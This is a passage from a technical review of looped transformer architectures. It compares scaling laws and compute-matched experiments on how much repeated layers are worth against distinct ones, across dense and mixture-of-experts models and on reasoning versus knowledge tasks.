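with fitted values c = 1.11, p = 0.24 and q = 1.02. With one loop, g is 1. As r and b grow, g levels off at exp(c), or about 3, so by this law no number of loops makes a block worth more than about three distinct ones.

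The exponent for backward loops, q, is more than four times the exponent for forward loops, p, so loops without gradients add little. Xiong and colleagues started with every loop receiving gradients, then doubled the forward loops without extending the backward pass. The loss changed by less than 0.007 nats in all 24 combinations of model size and training text they compared.

### Why fewer, fully trained loops win

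A backward pass through the block takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the compute for r loops with backpropagation through the last b is proportional to r + 2b. Four loops with full backpropagation take 4 + 2 × 4 = 12 units, the same as eight loops with backpropagation through only the last two (8 + 2 × 2 = 12).

According to the formula for g, the best way to divide a fixed number of units between forward and backward passes is in the ratio p to q. A backward pass takes twice as many units as a forward pass, so this means q/(2p), or about 2.2, backward passes for every forward pass. But the backward pass cannot cover more loops than the model runs, so the best choice is to cover all of them.

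Xiong and colleagues tested this with pairs of models that had the same size, the same 17.2 billion training tokens and the same compute.

| Model size | Loss, 8 loops, last 2 trained | Loss, 4 loops, all trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 2.521 | 2.493 | 0.028 |
| 120M | 2.384 | 2.370 | 0.015 |
| 240M | 2.278 | 2.264 | 0.014 |
| 480M | 2.185 | 2.174 | 0.011 |
| 1B | 2.114 | 2.106 | 0.009 |

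The fully trained loops do better at every size, though by less in the larger models. All sizes were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger models had less text per parameter, and the table doesn't show whether the smaller advantage comes from that or from model size. In all 24 combinations, two fully trained loops also beat four loops with only the last one trained, by 0.023 nats on average.

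Truncation still helps if the loop count is fixed. Under the law, the best choice for a model that must run eight loops is to train only the last two and use the savings for a larger model and more text, which reaches the same loss with 34% less compute. This agrees with the lower losses Schwethelm and colleagues saw with truncation. But a designer who can run fewer loops can do better still.

The result may not carry over to Parcae, which also picks its loop count at random during training. Xiong and colleagues say that testing this would require a direct comparison.

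### Why two loops come out best

The next table shows the effective size and compute for each loop count under the law from *Truncate or Not?*, with full backpropagation and about half the parameters in the loop. Both are multiples of the stored parameters. The last column divides compute by effective size to show how much more compute a looped model needs than a standard one for the same quality.

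| Loops | Worth of the looped block, in distinct blocks | Effective size | Compute per token | Compute per effective parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 1.46 | 1.51 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 1.76 | 2.52 | 1.43 |
| 8 | 2.80 | 1.91 | 4.55 | 2.38 |
| 16 | 2.94 | 1.98 | 8.61 | 4.34 |

The second loop is worth almost as much as a new block, so a two-loop model needs only 3% more compute than a standard model of equal quality. The third and fourth loops together are worth about 0.6 of a new block but use as much compute as two. Two loops are therefore the best looped setting, but a larger model without looping is better if there is room to store it.

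Xiong and colleagues checked this by training a two-loop model and a standard model at each of three compute budgets, using the best model size and amount of training text for each. The looped model's loss was higher by 0.008, 0.004 and 0.001 nats, though the last difference is smaller than its standard error. The looped model had 27% to 32% fewer parameters outside the embedding.

Training the looped model from the largest budget on 8% more text, and therefore with 8% more compute, lowered its loss to 2.359, compared with 2.366 for the standard model. The looped model had 344 million non-embedding parameters, 27% fewer than the standard model's 471 million.

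In the paper's headline result, the looped model used 8% more compute than the standard model. By the paper's own law, a standard model with that much more compute would improve by about 0.009 nats, enough to cancel the looped model's lead. The experiment therefore shows that two loops can save about a quarter of the parameters for a small amount of extra compute, but not that looping makes better use of compute than a larger standard model.

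Looping is more attractive when memory limits the number of parameters, because the alternative is to use extra compute to train on more text, which helps a small model less and less. By the law, two loops become the best choice once the standard model would see about 14 to 17 tokens per parameter. In the runs, four loops overtook two at about 200 tokens per parameter for the three smaller sizes. The best loop count eventually grows as the 0.24 power of compute, so ten times the compute would call for about 1.7 times as many loops. Prairie and colleagues found faster growth for Parcae, as the 0.40 power of compute.

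### The two studies disagree about the second loop

At φ = 0.46, the second pass through a block is worth 0.38 of a new block, compared with 0.91 under the law in *Truncate or Not?*. The measured losses differ in the same direction. At about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the best two-loop model is behind the best standard model by 0.029 nats in the study by Schwethelm and colleagues and by 0.001 nats in *Truncate or Not?*.

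Depth may be part of the explanation. Schwethelm and colleagues always compare models that execute the same number of layers. Xiong and colleagues derive the worth of a loop by comparing looped models with standard models that run the same stack once, so their looped models are deeper. If depth itself helps at these sizes, the value of a loop in their law includes that benefit.

Another experiment in *Truncate or Not?* supports this reading. Xiong and colleagues trained the looped model and a version with separate weights for each of the two loops on the same text. Both versions had the same depth, width and compute per token. The version with separate weights did better by 0.009 to 0.017 nats at four sizes. Their law predicted a gap of only 0.003 to 0.004 nats, so it underestimates how much sharing weights hurts performance.

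The studies also differ in batch size, learning-rate schedule, and how much of the model loops. In the two-loop models, the loop accounts for 16 of 20 layer executions in the first study and roughly two-thirds in the second. Schwethelm and colleagues warn that values of φ measured against different baselines are not comparable.

Both studies still find that a standard model is best when its size is unconstrained, and that each further loop helps less. The penalty for the second loop is less certain, and it matters most in practice because two loops come closest to being worthwhile.

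### What the laws cannot settle

Both laws predict validation loss, but the worth of a loop can vary by skill. When Schwethelm and colleagues fitted their law to the loss on correct answers to test questions, φ was 0.58 for factual knowledge and 0.71 for reading comprehension. The results for maths word problems and simple reasoning tasks were too noisy to fit. A low φ on ordinary text therefore doesn't rule out loops being worth more for reasoning.

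The models are also small. All 592 runs in *Truncate or Not?* used about 2.7 × 10²² FLOPs in total, roughly a twentieth of the estimate for Ouro-2.6B alone, so applying these laws to Ouro requires a long extrapolation. If they hold at that scale, four loops through 2.6 billion parameters would be worth about 4.9 billion distinct parameters at φ = 0.46, or 6.5 billion by the other law. Both figures are below the 8 billion that Zhu and colleagues claim, which fits the suspicion that Ouro's data account for some of its benchmark results.

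Predictions for higher loop counts depend on the formula. The weight r^φ grows without limit, and Schwethelm and colleagues describe it as an approximation for the range they tested. In *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026) fitted three formulas to dense models, in which every token uses all the parameters. They used models with up to eight loops for the fit, then predicted the loss at sixteen. The typical error was 0.257 nats for a formula that counts every loop as a new block, 0.031 for r^φ and 0.009 for a formula with a ceiling. Xiong and colleagues ran a similar test and got errors of 0.034 for a power law and 0.012 for their own formula. The evidence that the weight levels off is good, but the height of the ceiling is an extrapolation.

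Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models may have a higher ceiling. Every loop of a dense model uses the same weights, but an MoE router can send a token to different experts on each pass, so a loop can use parameters that the previous one did not. Chen and colleagues found that loss kept falling over more loops when there were more experts to choose from, while dense models levelled off earlier. In their law, the ceiling therefore rises as the share of parameters active for each token falls, so a value of φ from dense models would probably underestimate what loops are worth in a large MoE model. Most earlier scaling studies of looped MoE models, including SMELT, used only two loops in their main analyses, so they offer little evidence on how far the gain continues.

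## Can a looped model beat a standard one at equal training cost?

In the two scaling studies of dense models, the best plain two-loop model had a loss 0.001 to 0.06 nats higher than the best standard one at equal training FLOPs. Three papers from the second half of 2026 report that looped models beat standard ones at equal training cost, but they define equal cost differently. Gao and colleagues match training time. *SMELT* matches FLOPs, stored parameters and the memory needed during generation. *How to Loop Your Transformer* compares a second loop with training on twice as much text.

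### Loopie: equal training time

Gao and colleagues at IQuest Research built two MoE models called Loopie, each with two loops. Loopie-20B-A2B stores 20 billion parameters and uses 2 billion for each token. Loopie-6B-A0.6B stores 6 billion and uses 0.6 billion. The standard model in their main comparison is a 30B-A3B design modelled on Qwen3.

Loopie runs each layer twice in a row (1, 1, 2, 2), which is called a layer-loop, whereas Ouro runs the whole stack and then repeats it (1, 2, 1, 2), which is called a model-loop. The researchers trained the 6B model both ways and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. The layer-loop trailed at first, but overtook the model-loop after about 1.2 trillion tokens and improved faster from then on. That is 2,000 tokens per active parameter, far more than most experiments on loop order have used. The researchers suggest that the model-loop falls behind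 because a layer's two passes are far apart. When a 48-layer stack repeats, its third layer also runs as the 51st, where the hidden states may need quite different processing. They acknowledge that the evidence for this is indirect.

A layer-loop is also easier to run on a large cluster, where the layers are often split among groups of chips, because both passes through a layer run on the same group. A model-loop has to send every batch from the last group back to the first, which can leave chips idle.

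Loopie's training recipe relies on saving memory. The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass, but training software can keep only the input to each unit of the model and recompute the rest. Loopie runs each layer twice in a row, so the researchers treat both runs as one unit. The memory for intermediate results then grows with the number of stored layers, regardless of how often each one runs.

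The researchers halve the number of stored layers, run each one twice and use the freed memory to double the batch on each chip. The chips then accumulate half as many batches before updating the parameters, so each update still covers the same number of tokens. The researchers use the time this saves to train a larger model. The table shows the candidates they considered, with memory calculated at the reference model's batch size.

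| Configuration | Width | Stored layers | Loops | Relative computation | Relative memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 30B-A3B | 2,048 | 48 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Starting point | 2,048 | 24 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Candidate 1 | 2,176 | 25 | 2 | 1.18 | 0.55 |
| Candidate 2 (chosen) | 2,304 | 27 | 2 | 1.42 | 0.63 |
| Candidate 3 | 2,432 | 28 | 2 | 1.65 | 0.69 |

They timed each candidate with its best hardware settings and picked the one whose training step time was closest to the standard model's. They attribute the 42% extra computation done in the same time entirely to the larger batch on each chip.

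Both models then trained on 800 billion tokens. Loopie's average benchmark score was lower until about 600 billion tokens and higher from then on. The evidence is a plot of the two models' scores, and the accompanying discussion doesn't give the size of the final lead. Loopie also beat standard models with 0.15 to 1 billion active parameters in four smaller comparisons. These models trained on 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter, which is a very large amount for their size.

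### Would Loopie's lead survive a different match?

Equal FLOPs would probably reverse the result at this length of training. Loopie uses 42% more computation per token, so it could process only about 560 billion tokens with the FLOPs that the standard model uses for 800 billion. At 560 billion tokens each, Loopie was still behind the standard model, which kept improving over the next 240 billion. Loopie might still win in a longer run, since it was improving faster, but the published comparison doesn't extend that far.

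The time saving also depends on memory being scarce. On chips with more memory, the standard model might be able to double its batch size too, and Loopie would lose much of its advantage. Gao and colleagues report consistent efficiency gains on several kinds of GPU, but they used the same method of saving intermediate results for every model. A standard model that recomputed more of these results instead of storing them could also free memory for a larger batch, though this would require some extra computation.

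They stopped at two loops because of a small-scale sweep. For several values of N, they compared a model that runs its layers N times with one that stores N times as many layers, training each on 250 billion tokens. The models with more distinct layers scored higher, and the looped models came closest to them at N = 2. The researchers caution that the standard model in the two-loop pair used substantially more compute, so this pair doesn't show that two loops are worse. Still, Loopie's advantage seems to come from using the memory that looping saves, since the sweep provides no evidence that a repeated layer is as good as a new one.

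The finished Loopie models were trained on another 2 trillion tokens of questions and worked answers, and then with reinforcement learning. The table compares the larger Loopie model with standard MoE models that have 2 to 3 billion active parameters. The Nemotron models are from Nvidia, and GPT-OSS is from OpenAI.

| Test | Loopie-20B-A2B | Qwen3-30B-A3B Thinking | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron Cascade 2 | GPT-OSS-20B |
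|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 81.3 | 85.8 | 80.5 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
| BBH | 82.3 | 86.6 | 68.8 | 75.9 | 84.8 |
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 97.0 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 92.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 92.1 | 90.1 | 85.0 | 93.3 | 88.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 74.2 | 91.3 | 87.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 80.5 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 88.6 | 70.0 |

Across the fifteen tests in the full comparison, Loopie beats Qwen3 once, ties once and loses thirteen times. Qwen3 trained on 36 trillion tokens, about ten times as many as Loopie's 3.5 trillion in pretraining, so Loopie does well for the amount of text it used. The Nemotron models used 25 trillion tokens, from what the researchers describe as the same data source. But the 3.5 trillion figure excludes the 2 trillion tokens of questions and answers, and the models went through different post-training, so the 800-billion-token comparison is much better evidence about looping.

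### SMELT: equal FLOPs, parameters and cache

*SMELT*, by a team from Tsinghua University, ByteDance Seed and two other groups, matches looped and standard models more strictly than the other two papers do. A dense looped model can't match a standard one in both FLOPs and stored parameters, because running some layers twice at the same FLOPs per token means storing fewer parameters. An MoE model avoids this trade-off because each token uses only eight experts per layer, however many the layer stores.

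In the 12-layer example from the first section, running the middle six layers twice requires a narrower model, which also shrinks every expert. The team restores the lost parameters by raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. It also adjusts the attention heads so that the six extra layer executions barely enlarge the KV cache. The looped model still trains on the same tokens as the standard one. Inside the loop, the model multiplies each update to the hidden state by one half, as Loop-μP does for two loops.

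The team tested depth, loop placement and loop count on models with about 200 million active parameters. They readjusted every model to have the same FLOPs, parameter count and cache size. The next table shows validation loss at different depths, with about 85% of the parameters inactive for any given token.

| Layers executed | Standard | Looped twice in the middle | Layers stored by the looped model |
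|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.964 | – | – |
| 12 | 1.945 | 1.959 | 8 |
| 15 | 1.946 | 1.939 | 10 |
| 18 | 1.954 | 1.926 | 12 |
| 21 | – | 1.943 | 14 |

The best looped model beats the best standard one by 0.019 nats. Extra depth alone can't explain this, because an 18-layer standard model under the same budgets does worse than a 12-layer one. But at 12 executed layers, the looped model loses by 0.015 nats, so looping helps here only when it also makes the model deeper than the best standard one. The team suggests, but didn't test, that shared layers are easier to train at that depth because their second pass is closer to the output and gives them a more direct gradient.

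Looping the middle half of the layers gave the lowest loss of the seven spans tested, both with 85% and with 95% of the parameters idle. At 95%, the loss was 1.874 without looping, 1.852 with the middle half looped and 1.860 with every layer looped. Looping a third of the layers (1.852) or two-thirds (1.854) worked about as well as looping half. The team attributes the advantage of looping only the middle to the first and last layers having specialised roles and benefiting from their own parameters.

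In the loop-count test, two loops gave a loss of 1.926, compared with 1.939 for three and 1.936 for four. Each extra loop requires a narrower model, so the test shows only that two loops are best under this method of matching. All these results come from single training runs.

### How much training compute does SMELT save?

The team then trained 16 pairs of models, at four sizes and four levels of sparsity (the share of parameters idle for each token). The largest models have 54 billion parameters, excluding the embedding. Each model trained on up to 215 billion tokens, and the team took finished versions at six points during training, which gives 96 matched comparisons.

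To estimate the saving, it fitted the same kind of scaling law separately to each design:

L = E + A × (1 − S)^b × F^(−a) + K × D^(−c).

Here F is the training FLOPs per token, S is the sparsity, D is the number of training tokens, and the other six quantities are fitted constants. The fit leaves out the models with no sparsity, which behave differently. The looped models have a larger a (0.389 compared with 0.370) and a larger c (0.701 compared with 0.659), so their loss falls faster with both model size and training data. The team used the two laws to calculate how much less compute the looped design needs to reach the same loss when both designs divide their budgets optimally. The table gives the saving, with 95% intervals in brackets.

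| Training FLOPs used by SMELT | 85% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 97% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 10.0% (1–22) | 7.8% (3–15) | 6.8% (4–14) |
| 10²¹ | 18.0% (8–28) | 15.8% (10–25) | 14.7% (8–25) |
| 10²², extrapolated | 23.5% (8–42) | 20.9% (0–48) | 19.6% (0–51) |

The 6.8–18.0% in the paper's abstract covers the first two rows. SMELT's largest training run used 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the last row is a forecast, and two of its three intervals extend down to zero. The intervals show how much the result depends on which combinations of size and sparsity enter the fit, not how much it would change if the team trained the same models again. Ouro-2.6B's training used more than 200 times as much compute as SMELT's largest run, so it is unclear whether the saving would keep growing all the way to commercial scale.

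### What the second pass changes

SMELT also leads on benchmarks, winning 83 of 96 comparisons on the average score across 22 standard language-model tasks. On MMLU, it wins 29 of the 30 pairs in which the standard model is clearly above chance. A lower loss would normally produce some improvement, so the team estimated how well a standard model with the same loss would score. SMELT exceeded this estimate by 0.9 points on the 22 tasks and by 1.3 points on MMLU. The excess is small but was larger in the bigger models.

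At a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs and 95% sparsity, SMELT saves the most training compute on code (20.4%) and the least on web text (14.8%). It also gains more on long documents than on short ones, whereas adding experts or active parameters to a standard model does not produce this difference. Across 16 tasks, SMELT's average lead is 1.9 points when the prompt includes worked examples and 0.9 points without them.

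Attention may be part of the reason. Standard transformers often direct a large share of their attention at the first token of a text, whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. In SMELT, the second pass through a layer puts less attention there than the first pass does. In a bracket-matching task, the attention head that mattered most to the model's predictions put 60% of its attention on the first token in the first pass and 2% in the second. The share on the answers in the worked examples rose from 24% to 85%. These figures come from one head and one prompt, but the sink also shrank across nearly all the looped heads on ordinary text. In the standard model, it grew in later layers.

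In most other respects, the second pass builds on the first. A head's eight most-attended tokens overlap by 56% to 66% between passes, about twice the overlap between different heads of the same layer. The two passes update the hidden state in similar directions, with larger updates on the second. The choice of experts changes more, and in the sparsest models a token keeps only two or three of its eight experts on the second pass. These measurements describe how a trained model behaves, and the team says the cause of the gain is still an open question.

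### Two loops or twice as much text?

*How to Loop Your Transformer*, from Meta's FAIR and MIT, tests dense models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. It measures quality in bits per byte, a form of next-token loss that doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. Training budgets run from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter, whereas the Chinchilla study found that about 20 were best for dense models when only total compute is limited.

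The data-efficiency comparison uses 1B-parameter models. The researchers fitted a curve to the standard models' results and used it to estimate how much training text a standard model would need to match each looped one. Every looped design needed less text than that estimate. The parameter counts are essentially the same, but the looped models use more compute per token, so this result shows only that they need less training text.

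To compare training compute, the researchers trained two-loop models on 80 tokens per parameter and standard models on 160, at sizes from 100 million to 1 billion parameters. The looped models reached the same quality with fewer training FLOPs. The paper plots the size of this advantage but gives no number for it.

A second loop less than doubles the training compute per token in these models, because the output step runs only once. In the 1B model, the output step contains 263 million of the 967 million parameters outside the input embedding, so by the usual FLOP formula a second loop adds about 73% to the compute per token. In the 100M model, the output step has most of the parameters, and a second loop adds 27%.

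The choice of 80 and 160 tokens per parameter also favors the looped models. At 160, a standard model is well past the point where more text is a good use of compute. A larger standard model trained on 80 tokens per parameter would probably also have done better for the same FLOPs. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a second loop is a better use of compute than more text when a model's size is fixed and it has already seen a lot of text. Parcae's results suggest the same.

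Across all the training lengths, even the best two-loop design doesn't improve on the best quality already achievable with a given number of FLOPs. This fits the paper's view that distinct layers are preferable where there is room to store them. Four loops used compute less efficiently than two.

They also found that the best part of the model to loop depends on the budget. Looping all the layers generally gave the best quality for a fixed number of parameters, while looping only the middle layers improved quality more for a small amount of extra compute. Looped 1B models beat the standard one on six of eight question-answering and reasoning tasks when all of them trained on 160 tokens per parameter, but the looped models used much more compute.

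### Letting the loops differ

The Meta and MIT researchers also asked whether using exactly the same weights in every loop makes later loops less effective. They gave each loop its own low-rank adapter, which adds a small correction, the product of two thin matrices, to the shared weights. In the best version, each loop learned its own mixture of several corrections.

The adapters made little difference at two loops but clearly helped at four and eight. In 300M models, they added 1.1% to 4.3% to the parameter count, whereas doubling the number of distinct layers added 51.4%, so adapters are useful for improving a looped model when storage is limited. However, the standard model with twice as many distinct layers still had a lower loss than the adapted looped models at similar training FLOPs.

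The weak effect at two loops could mean that sharing weights does little harm with so few loops, or that the corrections were too small to help. Xiong and colleagues' test of fully separate weights suggests that sharing does some harm even at two loops.

### Why do the studies disagree?

The table sets the three favourable results beside the two scaling studies from the previous section. All the entries concern two loops.

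| Study | Model type | Held equal | Main difference left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schwethelm and colleagues | Dense | Training FLOPs, executed depth | Looped stores fewer parameters | Standard ahead by 0.03–0.06 nats |
| Xiong and colleagues | Dense | Training FLOPs | Looped stores fewer parameters | Standard ahead by 0.001–0.008 nats |
| *How to Loop Your Transformer* | Dense | Stored parameters | Looped sees half as much text | Looped needs fewer FLOPs |
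| *SMELT* | MoE | FLOPs, parameters, cache, text | Training time | Looped saves 6.8–18.0% of FLOPs |
| Gao and colleagues | MoE | Training time, text | Looped does 42% more computation and stores a third fewer parameters | Looped ahead after 600 billion tokens |

The studies probably disagree largely because they gave the looped model different parameter counts and depths. Schwethelm and colleagues gave it fewer parameters and no extra depth, and it lost clearly. Xiong and colleagues let it become deeper, and the gap nearly closed. SMELT allowed extra depth and also restored the lost parameters, and the looped model won. Restoring the parameters was not enough without the extra depth, since the looped model still lost in SMELT's depth test, where both models executed 12 layers.

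No single study has separated the two effects. The simplest test would be to train SMELT's looped model with 192 experts per layer instead of 288, with everything else unchanged. The closest evidence comes from two other MoE studies that *SMELT* summarises. Ryan Lee and colleagues matched FLOPs but not stored parameters, and their looped MoE model had a higher loss than the standard one. LoopMoE matched both and beat the standard model on eight of nine benchmarks at 3 billion parameters and on all nine at 9 billion. The two studies also looped different parts of the model, so matching stored parameters may not fully explain their different results.

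Lee's result shows that using an MoE isn't enough for a looped model to beat a standard one. The MoE design may also help by letting a token use new experts on its second pass. But if that were the main source of the gain, the sparsest models, which change the most experts, should benefit most. SMELT's estimated savings are slightly smaller in those models, though the intervals overlap too much to establish a trend. SMELT's models with no sparsity don't settle the question either, because only the standard one uses all its experts. The looped one still chooses eight from a larger pool, so the comparison doesn't show how a fully dense looped model would perform.

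Researchers have tested the loop count more directly. In SMELT, Loopie and the dense experiments from Meta and MIT, two loops worked better than more when compute was limited, so Ouro's four were probably a poor choice on this criterion. But for MoE models, the best loop count depends on how the designer offsets the compute that extra loops add. SMELT narrows the whole model. *Looping Beyond Twice* keeps the width and uses fewer experts on each pass as the executed depth rises from 10 layers to 60. *How to Loop MoE* (2026) holds the parameters and compute per token fixed, gives each pass its own attention weights and redistributes the experts. It recommends more experts per layer and more passes for sparse looped models.

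The choice of which layers to loop partly explains the size of the gain, but not whether a looped model beats a standard one. In SMELT's tests, looping the middle half of the layers beat the standard model by 0.019 to 0.022 nats, and looping every layer still beat it by 0.012 to 0.013. Schwethelm and colleagues also kept the outer layers separate, but their looped models lost. The order of the loops doesn't decide the outcome either, since Loopie and SMELT both beat standard models, Loopie with a layer-loop and SMELT by repeating its middle layers as a block.

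The amount of training also matters. SMELT's estimated saving grows by about eight percentage points between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs. If it grew by a similar amount between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰, it would be near zero at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, which is within the range of Schwethelm and colleagues' main experiment. Loopie, too, pulled ahead only late in training. However, when Schwethelm and colleagues trained a four-loop model with 20 times their largest budget, the gap did not narrow, so a small budget is unlikely to fully explain their result.

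Tuning is the least tested explanation. The Meta and MIT researchers used one peak learning rate for all their models, although the best rate can change with model size and, if the loop's updates aren't rescaled, with the loop count. SMELT rescales these updates, but its tests of depth, span and loop count don't measure how much the rescaling contributes. A full search for the best learning rate in both designs, at several sizes, would show whether tuning explains any of the smaller gaps.

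Defining cost differently could also change the verdict on SMELT. SMELT matches arithmetic but not running time, and warns that repeated layers and sparse routing may run less efficiently. If the looped model ran 15% fewer operations per second than the standard one, its 14.7% saving in arithmetic at 10²¹ FLOPs would save no time. Loopie's lead is in running time, and it depends on doing extra arithmetic efficiently. Neither paper shows a looped model winning on both measures.

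### Independent evidence

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an independent replication or rebuttal of either Loopie or SMELT. LoopMoE comes closest to a confirmation, but it doesn't match the KV cache. The groups are also not entirely separate, since SMELT's acknowledgements thank the lead authors of both Loopie and Ouro for their input.

*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) tests looping when training text is scarce. The researchers registered their comparison and decision rule before seeing the final results of the deeper standard models, and they chose a separate learning rate for each depth. They evaluated the models on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. With text-only training, a looped model with 97 million parameters scored 76.16%, 5.36 points more than a 48-layer standard model that needs the same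 compute to run.

Most of that lead comes from the weakness of the 48-layer model, which had a lower training loss than the shallower standard models but a worse BLiMP score. This is a typical sign of overfitting, and shared weights may protect a looped model from it. The best standard model in the text-only comparison was the shallowest, at 75.21%, and the looped model beat it by less than a point.

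## Do loops help reasoning more than they help knowledge?

The comparisons so far have relied mostly on average loss, which mixes different skills. To state where someone was born, a model must have the fact stored in its parameters, and running the same parameters again adds no storage. To name the teacher of someone's instructor, it has to find one fact and use it to look up another, and a second pass through the same layers could do the second lookup. This suggests the hypothesis that loops help much more with combining facts than with remembering them. If so, a looped model could be a good choice for reasoning even if its loss is slightly higher than that of a standard model trained with the same compute.

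### Tasks that need depth but little knowledge

In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) compared looped models with two standard baselines, one with the same number of parameters and one with the same compute and executed depth.

The first experiments used three artificial tasks that a model must answer without writing out any steps. The first task is to add 32 three-digit numbers. The second is to start at the end of a string and make 32 jumps, each to the letter after an earlier occurrence of the current letter. The third is to solve school-style maths problems written as linked equations modulo 7. The table gives accuracy in percent.

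| Task | One layer, run once (equal parameters) | One layer, looped | Standard model with equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0 | 99.6 (12 loops) | 100.0 (12 layers) |
| 32 jumps | 49.0 | 99.5 (6 loops) | 99.6 (6 layers) |
| Maths problems | 24.5 | 73.2 (8 loops) | 73.2 (8 layers) |

On these tasks, a single looped layer does about as well as a stack of 6 to 12 distinct layers. But the tasks require almost no stored knowledge, so having fewer parameters hardly matters.

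### The same test on language models

Saunshi and colleagues then trained language models on 250 billion tokens. The largest standard model has 24 layers and about 1 billion parameters. The looped models all execute 24 layers too, so they match its compute. Closed-book questions test memory, while open-book questions come with a passage containing the answer. The "reasoning primitives" are short puzzles about the values of variables. Scores are in percent, and lower perplexity is better.

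| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| Standard, 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 layers, looped twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, only the middle 4 looped | 7.81 | 11.0 | 32.3 | 28.3 | 56.5 |
| Standard, 4 layers | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
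| 4 layers, looped six times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Every looped model beats the standard model with equal parameters. How they compare with the standard model with equal compute depends on the task. The models that loop their whole stack close 37% to 58% of the gap between these two baselines on closed-book questions, 56% to 72% on open-book questions and at least 77% on maths. They beat the equal-compute model on the reasoning primitives.

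In a further series, Saunshi and colleagues looped a 4-layer model up to 12 times and compared it with standard models of up to 48 layers. Accuracy on each group of tasks roughly followed

accuracy = α × log(executed depth) + β,

so each doubling of depth added about the same number of points. On the reasoning primitives, α was 1.19 times as large for loops as for new layers. On closed-book questions, loops gained much less. Going from 4 to 24 executed layers added 4.9 points with loops and 9.4 points with new layers.

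The 1.19 figure is weaker evidence for reasoning than it looks, because almost all of the gain on the primitives comes from reading the prompt more reliably. Half of the primitives only require the model to find a value in the prompt (a = 1, b = 2, b = ?). The other half require one more step, because one variable is defined by another (a = 1, c = a, c = ?). Compared with the 24-layer standard model, looping four layers six times raised average accuracy from 72% to 89% on the direct lookups, but only from 23% to 25% on the one-step chains.

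The model that loops only its middle layers doesn't fit the hypothesis either. It nearly matches the 24-layer model on closed-book questions with half as many stored layers, but loses that advantage on maths. The choice of layers to share can evidently matter as much as the kind of task.

Saunshi and colleagues trained a 24-layer model with an extra loss term that pushes each block of four layers to resemble the next. This model has the same number of parameters as an ordinary 24-layer model, uses the same compute, and reaches almost the same perplexity (7.38). It scored 36.4% on maths, compared with 29.3% for the ordinary model, and 12.5% on closed-book tests, compared with 11.2%. Three other block sizes gave maths scores between 31.0% and 32.8%. A repeated structure thus seems to help with maths in its own right, though this version saves no memory.

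### How loops can replace written steps

A model that writes a chain of thought reads each new token back in, which gives it another pass through its layers. Saunshi and colleagues prove that a looped model can do the equivalent internally. For any standard transformer that writes m tokens before its answer, there is a slightly larger looped transformer that gives the same answer after m loops.

The construction adds m blank positions after the prompt and counts the loops. In each loop, attention copies the latest result to the next blank position. The feed-forward network then turns that result into the token the standard model would have written, and blocks changes at all other positions. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. The method is also wasteful, because each loop processes every position but updates only one.

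Loops can do better on problems whose parts combine in parallel. Saunshi and colleagues prove that one layer can combine n elements of a finite group (for example, add n numbers modulo 7) in log₂ n loops, rounded up. Each loop doubles how many elements a partial result covers, so eight numbers take three loops and a thousand take ten. Earlier work had shown that a standard transformer can do this with log₂ n distinct layers, and the new result shows that these layers can all share the same weights.

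Zhu and colleagues apply the doubling idea to stored facts. Their looped transformer stores some of the links between items in its weights, gets the rest from the prompt, and computes whether a chain of links leads from one item to another. Each loop joins the paths found so far end to end. If no two connected items are more than D links apart, 1 + log₂ D loops are enough, with the logarithm rounded up. The proof assumes attention in both directions and a hard threshold in place of normalisation, so it doesn't cover Ouro.

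### How many facts can a looped model store?

To measure how much knowledge models store, Zhu and colleagues generated biographies of up to 500,000 invented people, with random attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer. A person's name gives no clue to these attributes, so a model has to memorize them. Picking one birth city out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits. If a trained model's average loss on the city is 0.64 bits, it has stored about 7 bits for each person's city. One person's attributes total 47.6 bits.

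The models had 1 million to 40 million parameters and were trained on each biography 1,000 times. They learned about 2 bits per parameter with either one loop or four. At that rate, storing the attributes of 500,000 people takes about 12 million parameters, however many times the model reuses those parameters.

The baselines had as many parameters as the four-loop models, so the four-loop models did about four times as much computation but stored no more facts. A standard model that used the same compute for four times as many layers would have room for about four times as many facts. The claim that loops don't add room for knowledge is the better-supported half of the hypothesis.

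### Does looping help to combine them?

Zhu and colleagues first test what they call knowledge manipulation with Mano, a set of arithmetic puzzles modulo 23, such as (a × b) + (c − d). The model has to recall the arithmetic, work out the order of operations and give the answer in a single token. The table shows the best accuracy from three runs, in percent, on expressions with 10, 16 and 24 operations. All the looped models execute 12 layers.

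| Model | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 12 layers | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |
| Standard, 2 layers | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 layers, looped six times | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| Standard, 3 layers | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 layers, looped four times | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| Standard, 6 layers | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
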